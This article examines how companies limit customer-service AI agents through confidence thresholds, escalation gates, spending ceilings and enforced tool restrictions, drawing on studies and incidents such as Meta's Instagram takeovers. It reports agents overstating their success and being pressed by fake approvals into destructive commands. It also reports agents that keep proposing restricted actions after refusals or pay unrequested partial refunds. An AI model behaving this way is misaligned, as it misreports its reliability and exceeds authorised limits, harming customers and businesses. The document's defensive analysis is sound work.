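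Both methods need labels, including labels for cases with high scores. If staff check only the refunds that the agent escalates, the retailer learns nothing about the ones it handles alone. If a new model or a rewritten prompt changes the scores, the old labels no longer apply.

Recalibration also can't distinguish a right case from a wrong one that looks the same. Shaikh simulated this by giving some of the failing cases the signals of successful ones. When 30% of the failures were disguised, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. Likewise, if the impostor's request to the retailer for a new account email has the same features as a genuine one, a recalibrated score can at best give both the average success rate for such requests.

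### From one step to a whole conversation

An agent takes several steps to issue a refund, and a confidence score for each step does not directly give a score for the whole refund. Multiplying the scores, so that ten steps with a 99% chance of success each give about 90%, is correct only if the steps fail independently. Usually they don't. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order will probably get the amount wrong as well.

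Lin and colleagues show how wrong the product of per-step confidence scores can be, using a two-step agent whose success depends on a single coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the agent succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

The same uncertainty affects more realistic cases. Suppose the retailer's agent finds the right order 95% of the time and calculates the right amount 95% of the time. The whole refund is then right in 90% to 95% of cases, depending on how often both steps fail together. The threshold of 0.933 lies inside that range, so the step scores aren't enough to determine whether the agent should act.

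*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes other ways to combine the step scores: taking the last, the lowest, or the average. Averaging is risky when one bad step can ruin the result. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50 average 0.941, which is high enough for a refund even though one step had only an even chance of being right.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) report the most relevant test of these choices for customer service. They ran five models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to the much stronger MiniMax-M3, on a set of tool-use tasks and on the retail, airline and telecom conversations of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They measured how well various scores separated successful conversations from failed ones.

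How well token probabilities separated successes from failures depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.725. Combining the same probabilities another way gave 0.228, so failures tended to score higher than successes. Of 240 combinations of score, model and task, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is chance level.

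Asking the model to assess its own transcript and comparing repeated runs both worked better on average than token probabilities. Even when Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best measure of each type for each model and task, the average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and about 0.71 for agreement on which actions to take. Self-assessment was good on some tasks and poor on others. On the airline tasks, the AUROC for one version ranged from 0.225 to 0.659 across the five models. Agreement was unreliable when an agent mostly failed, because its failed runs agreed with one another.

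These results are rough because the airline set has only 50 tasks and many of the differences between scores are within the margin of error. They also come from complete conversations, while a gate has to work before the refund goes out. When the researchers held an airline conversation fixed and repeated only the next action, the AUROC was at most 0.588. They warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without first testing it on the model and tasks in question.

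Agents also tend to overestimate themselves when they assess their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could still predict better than chance which tasks they were more likely to complete. Several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, and models built for reasoning did no better than the others. Inaccurate estimates led the models to poor decisions, though the decisions were roughly sensible given those estimates.

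An agent's confidence can be far higher than its actual success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed their own finished work, and a Gemini model predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. When they pooled early and late steps, the overall calibration hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. In a kettle conversation, the agent issues refunds in the late steps, so the retailer should measure calibration at the refund rather than across all the agent's messages.

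A company can also skip the step scores and train a model on whole conversations. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a learned function that takes the token probabilities from the entire run and returns one probability of success. The moderation predictor uses the same idea and has the same drawback, which is that labelled runs are slow and expensive to collect.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

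Many companies instruct the agent to escalate when it is unsure, and leave that judgment to the model instead of computing a confidence score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models behave when they can choose whether to escalate.

The researchers tested eight models from four families on five datasets of recorded human decisions. The datasets covered hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan applications, Wikipedia comments that may be toxic, pairs of films a viewer might prefer, and, as a side check, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model first predicted the human decision, then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the prompt also contained an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers varied this signal to find the accuracy at which each model escalated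 half the time, which they call the implicit threshold.

The escalation threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value above 100% means that the fitted line predicts escalation in more than half of cases even when the signal indicates perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's, so a company that upgraded from nano to mini without changing its instructions could find that its agent escalated far less often.

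The researchers removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid much of the error in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one about toxic comments. Whether a model was overconfident also didn't show how readily it would act without escalating. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but still escalated nearly everything.

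Next the researchers set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for an escalation, which makes 75% the correct confidence threshold. They then counted how often two models chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
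| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling a model the penalty for an error helped most when the model was also allowed to reason about it. Even then, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one in eight cases, although the prompt included both numbers it needed.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, removed almost all of these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly in essentially 100% of cases, including those about films, which it had not seen in training. Without the accuracy signal, it chose correctly in about 84% of cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most, only 48% to 68% of its choices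 were right.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the threshold formula, but not to estimate its own reliability. A live customer's request doesn't include the agent's accuracy in similar cases (91%, say), so the retailer would still have to produce that number.

Each of the five tasks is a single prediction with two possible answers, not a customer conversation. The model calls no tools and cannot ask anyone questions, so the thresholds may not carry over to a refund desk. The advice to measure a model's escalation behavior before relying on it probably still applies, since models varied so widely on tasks this simple.

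### A gate outside the model

The alternative is a gate, a separate program or model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. The agent proposes the 38-dollar refund, and the gate determines what happens to it. The company can read the gate's threshold, change it and log every decision, which it can't do when the threshold is implicit in a model's behavior.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small gate of this kind with three outcomes: execute the action, ask a human, or refuse. The gate takes in the task, the steps so far, any notes on the user's preferences and the proposed action, and produces a probability for each outcome. If "refuse" is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It allows the action if the result reaches the threshold, and otherwise asks a human.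 Lowering the threshold reduces the number of questions but can't turn a refusal into an approval.

The researchers trained and tested the gate on 9,203 recorded steps from office software running on their own servers and from existing safety tests. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. The gate chose the right outcome in 91.0% of test cases, compared with 72.7% for the best general model, Claude Opus 4.7. It asked in 5.1% of the cases where it should have executed the step, and executed the step in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked.

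Part of that lead comes from training on the same labelling rules that the test applied, while the general models had only a prompt. The email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of training provides a fairer comparison. On that service, the gate scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%, and the rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%. Those figures are a better guide for a company whose customers aren't like those in any model's training data.

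The best threshold also differed between services: 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues took this to mean that riskier services end up with more cautious thresholds. But they chose each value to minimize the sum of the two error rates, which ignores how much harm each error does. The thresholds may differ only because the gate's probabilities mean different things on different services, which would be a reason to recalibrate them for each one. The retailer also couldn't use its 0.933 directly as a threshold, because the gate's number measures how strongly an action resembles those labelled "execute". The retailer would first have to learn how often refunds at each level turn out to be right.

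Such a gate has two other limits in customer service. First, "ask" in the office setting means asking the employee who gave the agent its task. At the retailer, the agent is talking to a customer who may be an impostor, so it has to send questions about authority to staff. Second, the gate missed about 7% of the actions it should have refused. A fixed rule that the agent can't change account emails has no such miss rate if the company's systems enforce it.

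This gate also took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's own 3.75 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a refund but wasteful for looking up a parcel, so the retailer could run the gate only on steps that change a record.

### Whether score thresholds are obsolete

My AskAI, which sells customer service agents and deliberately gives its clients no threshold to set, calls confidence thresholds a relic of the time before language models. It argues that older classifiers produced real probabilities, while a language model only rates itself. According to the company, ratings of the same answer vary between models and, within one model, by time of day. Instead of using a score, it would ask whether the agent has the information it needs to answer and whether the topic is one that a person should always handle.

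The studies of overconfidence support much of this. If a retailer asked its agent for a confidence score to compare with the 0.933 threshold, the score would often be a guess. My AskAI is also right that the information available to the agent matters. It reports that the agent at one client, Edel Optics, went from resolving 25% of conversations to 79% after gaining access to live order data. These are the vendor's own figures, and the vendor counts a conversation as resolved if nobody escalated it, so they do not show that the answers were correct.

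The historical argument is less convincing because the scores from Rasa's and AWS's older systems weren't true probabilities either, as both companies warned. Companies had to check those scores against outcomes too. The objection also applies almost entirely to stated confidence, not to token probabilities for a one-digit answer, agreement between runs, or a model trained on checked cases. An unstable or inflated raw score matters little if it still ranks cases and the company has labels to correct it.

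My AskAI's first question has the same problem, because something has to judge whether the retrieved passage answers the customer, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong. The company concedes this when it says that setting the confidence line is the vendor's job. The line still exists, but the client can't see it or adjust it to how serious its own errors would be.

How good a score has to be depends on the intent. For order status, the retailer can use a rough score, because errors do little harm and most cases are far from the threshold. For refunds, it should ask the model a yes-or-no question about eligibility and use the probability of the answer, perhaps combined with the retrieval match, with a correction fitted to several hundred refunds that staff have checked. For changes of account email, none of these studies comes close to demonstrating a score precise enough for the 0.998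 threshold.

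## Drawing and enforcing the zone of permitted actions

When no score is precise enough to rely on, as with changes of account email, the company has to decide whether to let the agent act by considering what the action does and what the company's systems can check.

### What puts an action inside or outside

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sorts an agent's actions with a few fixed questions: whether the action moves money and how much, whether it binds someone outside the company's control, and whether it changes stored data and the company can undo the change. A program answers these from the tool's specification, so an agent can't get milder treatment by describing an action differently. An effect on a third party takes priority over the other answers, because a company can put a price on lost money but can't cancel someone else's obligation on its own.

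Whether an action is reversible can depend on when it happens. The retailer can correct a delivery address at no cost until the parcel ships, but after that a correction involves the carrier. The system therefore has to check the order's status when it makes the change, because the parcel may have shipped while the customer was typing. In Chen's design, permission for an action lapses if the relevant data changes after the system grants permission.

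Another criterion is whether the company's systems can verify an action's preconditions. ITWeb gives a hypothetical example in which a finance department discovers that an agent has refunded a purchase outside the refund window, for an item the customer never returned. The retailer's order system holds the delivery date and its warehouse scans returned parcels, so an ordinary program can check both facts without using the model. No program can confirm that a kettle arrived cracked, so for claims like that the retailer relies mainly on the amount being small.

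Proof of identity matters more for some actions than for others. An impostor gains little from a refund to the real owner's card, but could take over the account by changing its email address. A customer who needs that change because they have lost access to their old inbox may be unable to sign in, which is the usual proof of identity.

Applied to the retailer, the criteria give this zone:

| Action | Decision | Main reason |
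|---|---|---|
| Report an order's status to a signed-in customer | Autonomous | It alters no record |
| Change the address on an unshipped order of up to $100 | Autonomous | The retailer can still reverse it |
| Refund up to $50 to the card that paid | Autonomous | The retailer can afford the loss |
| Refund more than $50 | Approval required | Size |
| Change the address on a larger or shipped order | Approval required | Size, or the carrier's involvement |
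| Make an exception to the returns policy | Approval required | No system can verify that it is justified |
| Change an account email | Never allowed | Identity, and the harm to the customer |
| Refund to a different card | Never allowed | The money may go to an impostor |
| Alter its own limits | Never allowed | It would defeat every other rule |

The 100-dollar limit on address changes is new. The first version of the zone let the agent redirect any unshipped order, including one worth 900 dollars.

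"Approval required" means the agent prepares the action and the system carries it out once a person approves it. "Never allowed" means the agent has no tool for the action. For example, if the agent is never allowed to change an account email, a member of staff verifies the customer's identity and makes the change in a separate system.

Removing a tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this with a user who claimed a manager's verbal approval and pressed a support agent to delete user accounts. When the agent had the administrator's tools, a destructive command went through in 23 of 60 trials. When a coordinating agent could pass the request to specialist agents, one of them an administrator, a destructive command went through in 3 of 60. None went through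 in the set-ups that blocked access to the administrator's tools.

### Two ceilings, with numbers

Aldridge and Krawciw express the action ceiling and the aggregate ceiling as two conditions. Let v(a) be the size of an action's consequence, such as the amount of a refund. The agent may take the action alone only if:

v(a) ≤ κ

and only if the total for all its unapproved actions in a set period, including this one, stays within a second limit:

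Σ v(a) ≤ K

An action above the ceiling goes to a person. Aldridge and Krawciw oppose automatic approval, but they also oppose automatic refusal, because a customer with a valid claim for 80 dollars should still get the money. They want someone other than the agent's developers to set and review both limits. They would also give a lower ceiling to an agent that acts directly than to one that only drafts actions for a person to confirm.

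The retailer sets κ at 50 dollars and K at 2,000 dollars over the past 24 hours.

| Unapproved refunds in the past 24 hours | Proposed refund | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $38 | The agent issues it, and the total becomes $1,238 |
| $1,238 | $80 | It goes to a person because it exceeds $50 |
| $1,975 | $38 | It goes to a person because the total would reach $2,013 |

The daily ceiling matters most when the agent repeats a mistake. Suppose someone uploads an outdated returns policy, and the agent wrongly approves 400 refunds of 45 dollars in a day. Each refund is below the action ceiling, so without a daily ceiling the retailer would pay out 18,000 dollars. With a daily ceiling, the agent issues 44 refunds totaling 1,980 dollars and sends the 45th to a person.

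The daily total must also leave room for ordinary business. If the agent normally issues 50 refunds a day averaging 25 dollars, it uses 1,250 dollars of its 2,000. If the number doubles after a holiday, about 20 refunds exceed the total and go to staff, and reviewing them costs 80 dollars. Aldridge and Krawciw would go further and stop all unapproved actions after a breach until someone has reviewed the agent. Stopping the agent suits the case of the outdated policy but is a heavy response to a busy day in January. An alert at 1,500 dollars would give staff time to find out whether the cause is an outdated policy or high demand.

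A rolling period is safer than a calendar day. If the total reset at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out 2,000 dollars just before and another 2,000 just after. Simultaneous requests can also break the limit. With the total at 1,960 dollars, an agent could approve a 38-dollar refund in each of two conversations, because each fits under the limit on its own, and bring the total to 2,036 dollars. Chen's design avoids this by reserving the amount in one shared ledger before any payment goes out. Agents on different channels should share a total too, especially if they run on the same model, because a vendor's update can introduce the same error into all of them at once.

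Even so, one customer could receive the whole 2,000 dollars in small payments. In Chen's simulation, a system that capped only individual payments held back a 500-dollar refund but released ten 50-dollar coupons. Chen closed this gap by adding up each customer's payments over a rolling period and checking linked payments as a whole before releasing the first. The retailer could limit unapproved payments to 100 dollars per customer in any 30 days.

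### Why neither limit can replace the other

The earlier case of the impostor showed why a confidence threshold needs to be paired with a limit on the agent's actions. The same problem can arise with an honest customer. In Aldridge and Krawciw's example, an agent confidently reads an ambiguous request as permission for something the customer did not want.

Dropping either limit would cost the retailer money. Without a ceiling, the threshold formula would let the agent issue a 1,000-dollar refund scored 0.997, since the threshold for that amount is 0.996. If scores near the top of the scale are right only 96% of the time, as in the earlier calibration example, the retailer would lose about 40 dollars on average to save a 4-dollar review. Without a threshold, the agent would complete all 1,000 refunds in the earlier coverage example. Each would be within the ceiling, but the errors would cost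 4,200 dollars, twice the total cost with a well-placed threshold.

Aldridge and Krawciw did not test the ceilings on a working agent. The logical point doesn't depend on a test, but finding the right values of κ and K requires one, and they give no figures that a shop could copy.

### Harm that has no price

A refund has a built-in value for v(a), but suspending an account or changing how a company shares a customer's data does not. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that each company score such actions on its own severity scale and apply the same ceilings to the scores.

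Scoring actions in dollars works better for single actions than for totals. If the retailer scores a change of account email at 2,000 dollars, the 50-dollar ceiling excludes it, and would still exclude it if the score were 1,000 or 5,000. But in the daily total, an address change scored at 40 dollars would count in full whether it was right or wrong, so 50 correct changes would exhaust the total. Order status answers at 8 dollars each would exhaust it after 250. The retailer should therefore keep a dollar total for payments and a separate count of address changes.

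A scale in dollars also tends to reflect the company's losses more than the customer's. Replacing a misdelivered parcel costs the retailer 40 dollars, however much the parcel mattered to the customer. If disclosing a home address could put someone in danger, that harm can't sensibly be measured against refunds, and a flat prohibition is easier to defend than a score.

A ceiling on executed actions does not limit what an agent says. It would not have applied to the airline chatbot in the tribunal case, which changed no record and moved no money. Aldridge and Krawciw extend v(a) to cover what customers can foreseeably do in reliance on the agent's words. This extension gives statements their proper weight, but a payment system cannot block them, so the retailer has to limit them in another way. For example, a program could insert the current returns policy word for word whenever a customer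 asks about it.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the payment system

A company can write "never refund more than 50 dollars" into the agent's instructions, and the model will usually comply. But as ITWeb points out, a spending limit in the instructions offers little protection if the payment system accepts larger amounts.

The retailer enforces the limit in the service that sends the money. The agent submits an order number and an amount. The service looks up the order itself, confirms that the customer paid at least that much and has not already had a refund, and compares the amount with both ceilings. It then refunds the original card or opens a request for approval. The agent has no password or key for reaching the card processor directly. The check for an earlier refund also guards against duplicate payments when a request times out and the agent tries again, a problem that ITWeb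 describes. The 50-dollar ceiling alone would not catch these, because two 38-dollar refunds for the same kettle would each fall below it.

Stettler and colleagues compared enforced and unenforced limits. They work for Skilder, whose product gives agents tools in bundles called roles, each with its own limits. In their test, a user asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the support role allowed at most $500 per call. The right response was to refund nothing and pass the request to a person. Six models each made ten attempts in every set-up.

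| Set-up | Right behavior | Enforced ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 3 of 60 | No |
| Specialist agents, all available | 57 of 60 | No |
| Specialist agents, support only | 54 of 60 | No |
| Skilder | 48 of 60 | Yes, and it held in 60 of 60 |

The specialist agents are the closest example of a limit written in the prompt, because their instructions included the support policy. They behaved well in 90% to 95% of trials, better than the agents under the enforced limit. But their refund tool would have let any agent refund the full $1,200. The single agent with every tool issued a refund in 54 of its 60 trials.

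The enforced ceiling held in all 60 trials, but the agent tried to exceed the 500-dollar limit in only one of them, and the check blocked that attempt. The trials also ran on a simulated copy of Skilder's controls, not the live product. The better reason to trust such a ceiling, provided every payment passes through the check, is that comparing two numbers gives the same answer every time.

Nine of the 12 failures under Skilder were partial refunds. The agent paid out exactly 500 dollars, which nobody had asked for, and the ceiling allowed it. The specialist agents restricted to support did the same in six trials. The enforced ceiling limited the worst possible loss but did not reduce the actual loss, since partial refunds came to 4,500 dollars with it and 3,000 dollars without it.

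The same thing could happen at the retailer if a customer asked for 80 dollars and the agent sent 50. Stettler and colleagues suggest requiring a record that the customer accepted the smaller amount or that a manager authorized it. The retailer's payment service could also reject any amount that doesn't match the price of an item in the order.

A system can enforce the order of steps as well as the amount. In another test, company policy required the agent to open a ticket, offer an extension and then offer a service credit before giving a refund. Without enforcement, the single agent with every tool gave the refund too early in nine of 30 trials, and the specialist agents did so in 18. Blocking the refund until the earlier steps were complete reduced early refunds to zero in both set-ups that used this rule, one with Skilder and one without.

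A blocked agent doesn't always go on to serve the customer. With Skilder, the enforced rule blocked an attempt in 12 trials, and the agent then completed a valid refund in eight of them. Skilder succeeded in 25 of 30 trials without the rule and 24 with it. The single agent with every tool succeeded in 20 without the rule and 27 with it. The refusal message probably has to include the missing step, and a case that stays stuck should go to a person.

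### Tying approval to the effect of an action

A rule that covers only the tool named "refund" leaves other ways to give a customer the same value, such as account credit or a free upgrade. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that approval should depend on an action's economic effect, whichever tool produces it. The company labels every tool that can transfer value to a customer, and one rule then applies to all of them.

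Even without malicious intent, an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to satisfy the customer. In Chen's live tests on two database tasks, three models averaged between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals for restricted actions after the system's first refusal. The system still prevented the loss in all 30 runs with a low limit, because it judged each new proposal by its effects.

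Taken literally, Tallam's rule would require a person to approve every transfer of value, including a 5-dollar coupon. The retailer can keep its small automatic refunds by counting refunds, credits and coupons together under the same ceilings. Tallam also requires approval for every payment that a company can't reverse, but applies this to bank transfers, where a single error can be far larger than 50 dollars. Tallam supports the design with worked examples and tests of its core software, and leaves a trial with live agents to later work.

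Tools that do one thing are easy to label by effect, but a general-purpose tool that passes commands to a database is much harder to label because its effect depends on the command. Chen found that such a tool could run a destructive command as if it were a milder action until the system examined the command itself. Customer service agents rarely need a tool like that, so the simplest course is not to give them one.

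### Limits in current products

Large vendors now sell agents that issue refunds under a ceiling. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers three additions to Amazon Connect Customer, a product for customer service departments. Clubic's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel* describes one of them, Resolutions, which AWS presented on November 30, 2026. The agent checks the order, consults the company's rules, starts the refund and sends the return label. A person steps in when a case needs a decision, such as whether to approve a refund above the company's ceiling. According to Clubic, AWS had presented this safeguard a year earlier with AgentCore, its service for running agents.

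AI agents could already process refunds in Amazon Connect. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) gives the example of a voice agent that greets a caller by name, looks up an order and processes a refund. AWS also claims more than 90% accuracy in predicting why a customer will get in touch, but that figure doesn't measure whether a refund is correct.

Skilder offers finer control, with a limit on the amount per call and a required order of steps for each role. The limit per call is an action ceiling, so it doesn't cap the total. Before relying on any product, the retailer should find out whether it can also cap the total per day and per customer, whether credits and coupons count towards those caps, and whether the payment system enforces them. If the product lacks a daily cap, the retailer can add one to its own payment service, where it will work with any vendor's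 agent.

### What a tight zone costs in service

Speed is much of the appeal of these agents. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, contrasts fixing problems at once with putting customers on hold. Leaving an action outside the permitted zone sacrifices some of that speed.

Chen measured the trade-off in a simulation with five scripted cases: a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud, a goodwill coupon, an address update and an account deletion request. The simulation penalized wrongful refunds, fraud, rule breaches and wrongful denials of valid requests. Without the penalty for wrongful denials, the safest system would be one that blocked everything.

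Chen compared a fixed cap with a budget. Under the budget, the system cautiously estimates the loss each risky action could cause, and allows the action only if it can set that amount aside from the remaining budget. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that went ahead, with riskier actions weighted more heavily.

| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
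| None | 1.00 | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 0.75 | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
| Budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

The fixed cap withheld a quarter of the agent's authority and prevented only 5% of the loss. A budget of 700 gave the agent slightly more authority with about half the loss. This is probably because a cap on amounts does little to prevent account deletions or fraudulent refunds below the cap. It therefore matters which actions the zone excludes, as well as how many.

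The lowest average loss, 13 dollars, came at an authority of 0.20. Raising authority to 0.63 added 39 dollars to the average loss, or about 9 dollars for each extra tenth. Beyond 0.63, each extra tenth added about 67 dollars. A company that valued an extra tenth of authority at between 9 and 67 dollars would do best to stop at 0.63. But Chen wrote the five cases and chose the losses, so the figures illustrate a method and can't be used to set a real shop's limit.

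The retailer can estimate its own cost of caution by turning the threshold formula around. If the agent gets a share e of its refunds wrong, a refund of x dollars costs e × (x + 10) on average, including the 10 dollars of staff time to correct a mistake. This equals the 4-dollar cost of a review when:

x = 4 / e − 10

In the earlier calibration example, the retailer expected 15 errors among the 700 refunds the agent completed, but there were 44. The break-even ceiling is about $177 with 15 errors and about $54 with 44. A $50 ceiling is therefore close to right if the scores are inflated. If they are accurate, the ceiling is too low, and sending a $100 refund to a person wastes about $1.64. Large refunds may also attract more dishonest claims, which would raise the error rate and lower the break-even ceiling.

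The customer's wait can matter more than the reviewer's time. If each delay costs the retailer another 3 dollars in goodwill, the break-even ceiling with 44 errors rises from 54 dollars to 101. The retailer doesn't know either figure at launch, so it starts with a ceiling of 50 dollars and records how often staff approve larger refunds exactly as the agent proposed them.

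## Failures in live deployments and which limit would have stopped them

The table sorts five publicised failures by whether the agent expressed any uncertainty and whether the safe zone enforced by the retailer's payment and account systems would have allowed the action.

| | Inside the retailer's zone | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent showed no doubt | Neither limit stops the error: Air Canada (2022), Cursor (2025), Facebook's ticket number (2026), Who Gives A Crap (2026) | The zone stops it: the Instagram takeovers (2026) |
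| The agent was unsure | The threshold stops it: none of the five | Either limit stops it: none of the five |

These placements are analysis, not findings by the companies. Only Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has explained the technical cause of a failure in any detail, and only for the Instagram case. The top row contains cases where the agent's reply expressed no doubt. An agent with a low confidence score and no threshold would have sounded the same, so a threshold might have caught some of these errors.

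Four of the five agents made a false statement but moved no money. Those cases count as inside the safe zone because a payment service can't block what an agent says.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. It could reset passwords and update profile settings, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. The product page, Meta's *Customer support*, also lists changes to contact information. The retailer does not give its agent this kind of authority.

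On June 1, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers claimed to have taken over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI assistant. The accounts taken over at that time included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior Space Force official.

Meta explained the incident in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company's account recovery tool, High Touch Support, could email password reset links to locked-out users. The system should have rejected any email address that did not match the one on the account. Because of a bug in separate code, it did not check this properly and sent links to people who did not own the accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such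 as a code from a phone.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that 20,225 people were affected. They date the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, an average of about 450 accounts a day. The total is probably a maximum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound because the rightful owners may have accessed some of the accounts themselves.

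*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents that give a larger figure for the whole attack. The hackers affected roughly 34,000 accounts, broke into 20,000 of them and changed more than 3,500 user names. Two-factor authentication may largely explain why they did not break into the other roughly 14,000. If so, a safeguard independent of the agent protected up to four in ten of the affected accounts.

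A confidence threshold would probably not have helped. The person wanted a reset link and the tool identified that request correctly, so a score for recognizing the intent would have been high. A score for the whole action would have had to include the chance that the person did not own the account, but an impostor's conversation can look just like an owner's.

Meta's rule about where to send the link was sound, but the system failed to enforce it. The retailer's zone is cruder. Its agent has no tool for changing an account's email, so there is no check that could fail. But Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% last year. If it withdrew the tool, some of those people would stay locked out.

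An aggregate ceiling might have limited the damage, depending on what it counted. A daily cap on all password resets would have to be higher than normal traffic, and 450 extra resets might not stand out on a service of Instagram's size. A cap on links sent to unfamiliar addresses could be very low, since the correct number was zero. But counting those links requires comparing addresses, which the system failed to do. A second program would have to compare them independently, for example by checking each day's completed resets.

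Meta's March announcement described another AI system that had prevented an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits. The Nebraska letter does not mention whether that system monitored accounts recovered through the support tool.

Meta and outside experts describe the failure differently. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. In *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a Reuters report published by Inside Retail, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift called it a "foundational architecture failure" because the model could take privileged actions without privileged access controls. Both explanations place the missing control outside the model, which implies that the system that carries out a reset must check who is asking.

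Experts in the Reuters report also linked the attack to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model depart from its instructions. If Meta's account is right, the attackers didn't need it, because even a model immune to manipulation would have passed on their requests, and the faulty system would still have sent the links.

Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required affected users to authenticate again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, attacks reportedly continued after Meta said it had fixed the flaw. 404 Media reports that victims could not reach a person for help.

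Isaac and Tan report that Meta decided internally to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave its other AI support products running. That is reasonable if only one check was missing. But other recovery systems could have the same kind of bug, and Meta had not yet reviewed them when it made the decision.

### A refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

The airline ruling mentioned earlier is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while researching flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare later. Lerners, a law firm, quotes its instruction to submit a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's employees later told Moffatt that the airline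 did not accept such applications after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt had not opened it.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed users of the chatbot a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that this was negligent misrepresentation and that Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's summary of a defense it rejected, that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity.

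The link to the correct policy did not protect the airline either. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal held that consumers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. The article also notes that this is not a court decision, so companies elsewhere should treat it more as a warning than as settled law.

Whether a threshold would have helped depends on what the score measured. If Air Canada's chatbot searched the airline's website and found the page it linked to, the retrieval match would have been high because the page was on the right subject, but a score for whether the page supported the answer should have been low. The chatbot may have worked differently, though, for example by attaching a fixed link to a scripted reply.

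The threshold would also have to reflect the cost of a wrong policy statement. At the retailer's $4 per review, an error that costs $650 requires a threshold of about 0.994, compared with 0.50 for order status. If an agent adds a remark about returns to an order status answer, the remark only has to meet the 0.50 threshold, which is far too low for it.

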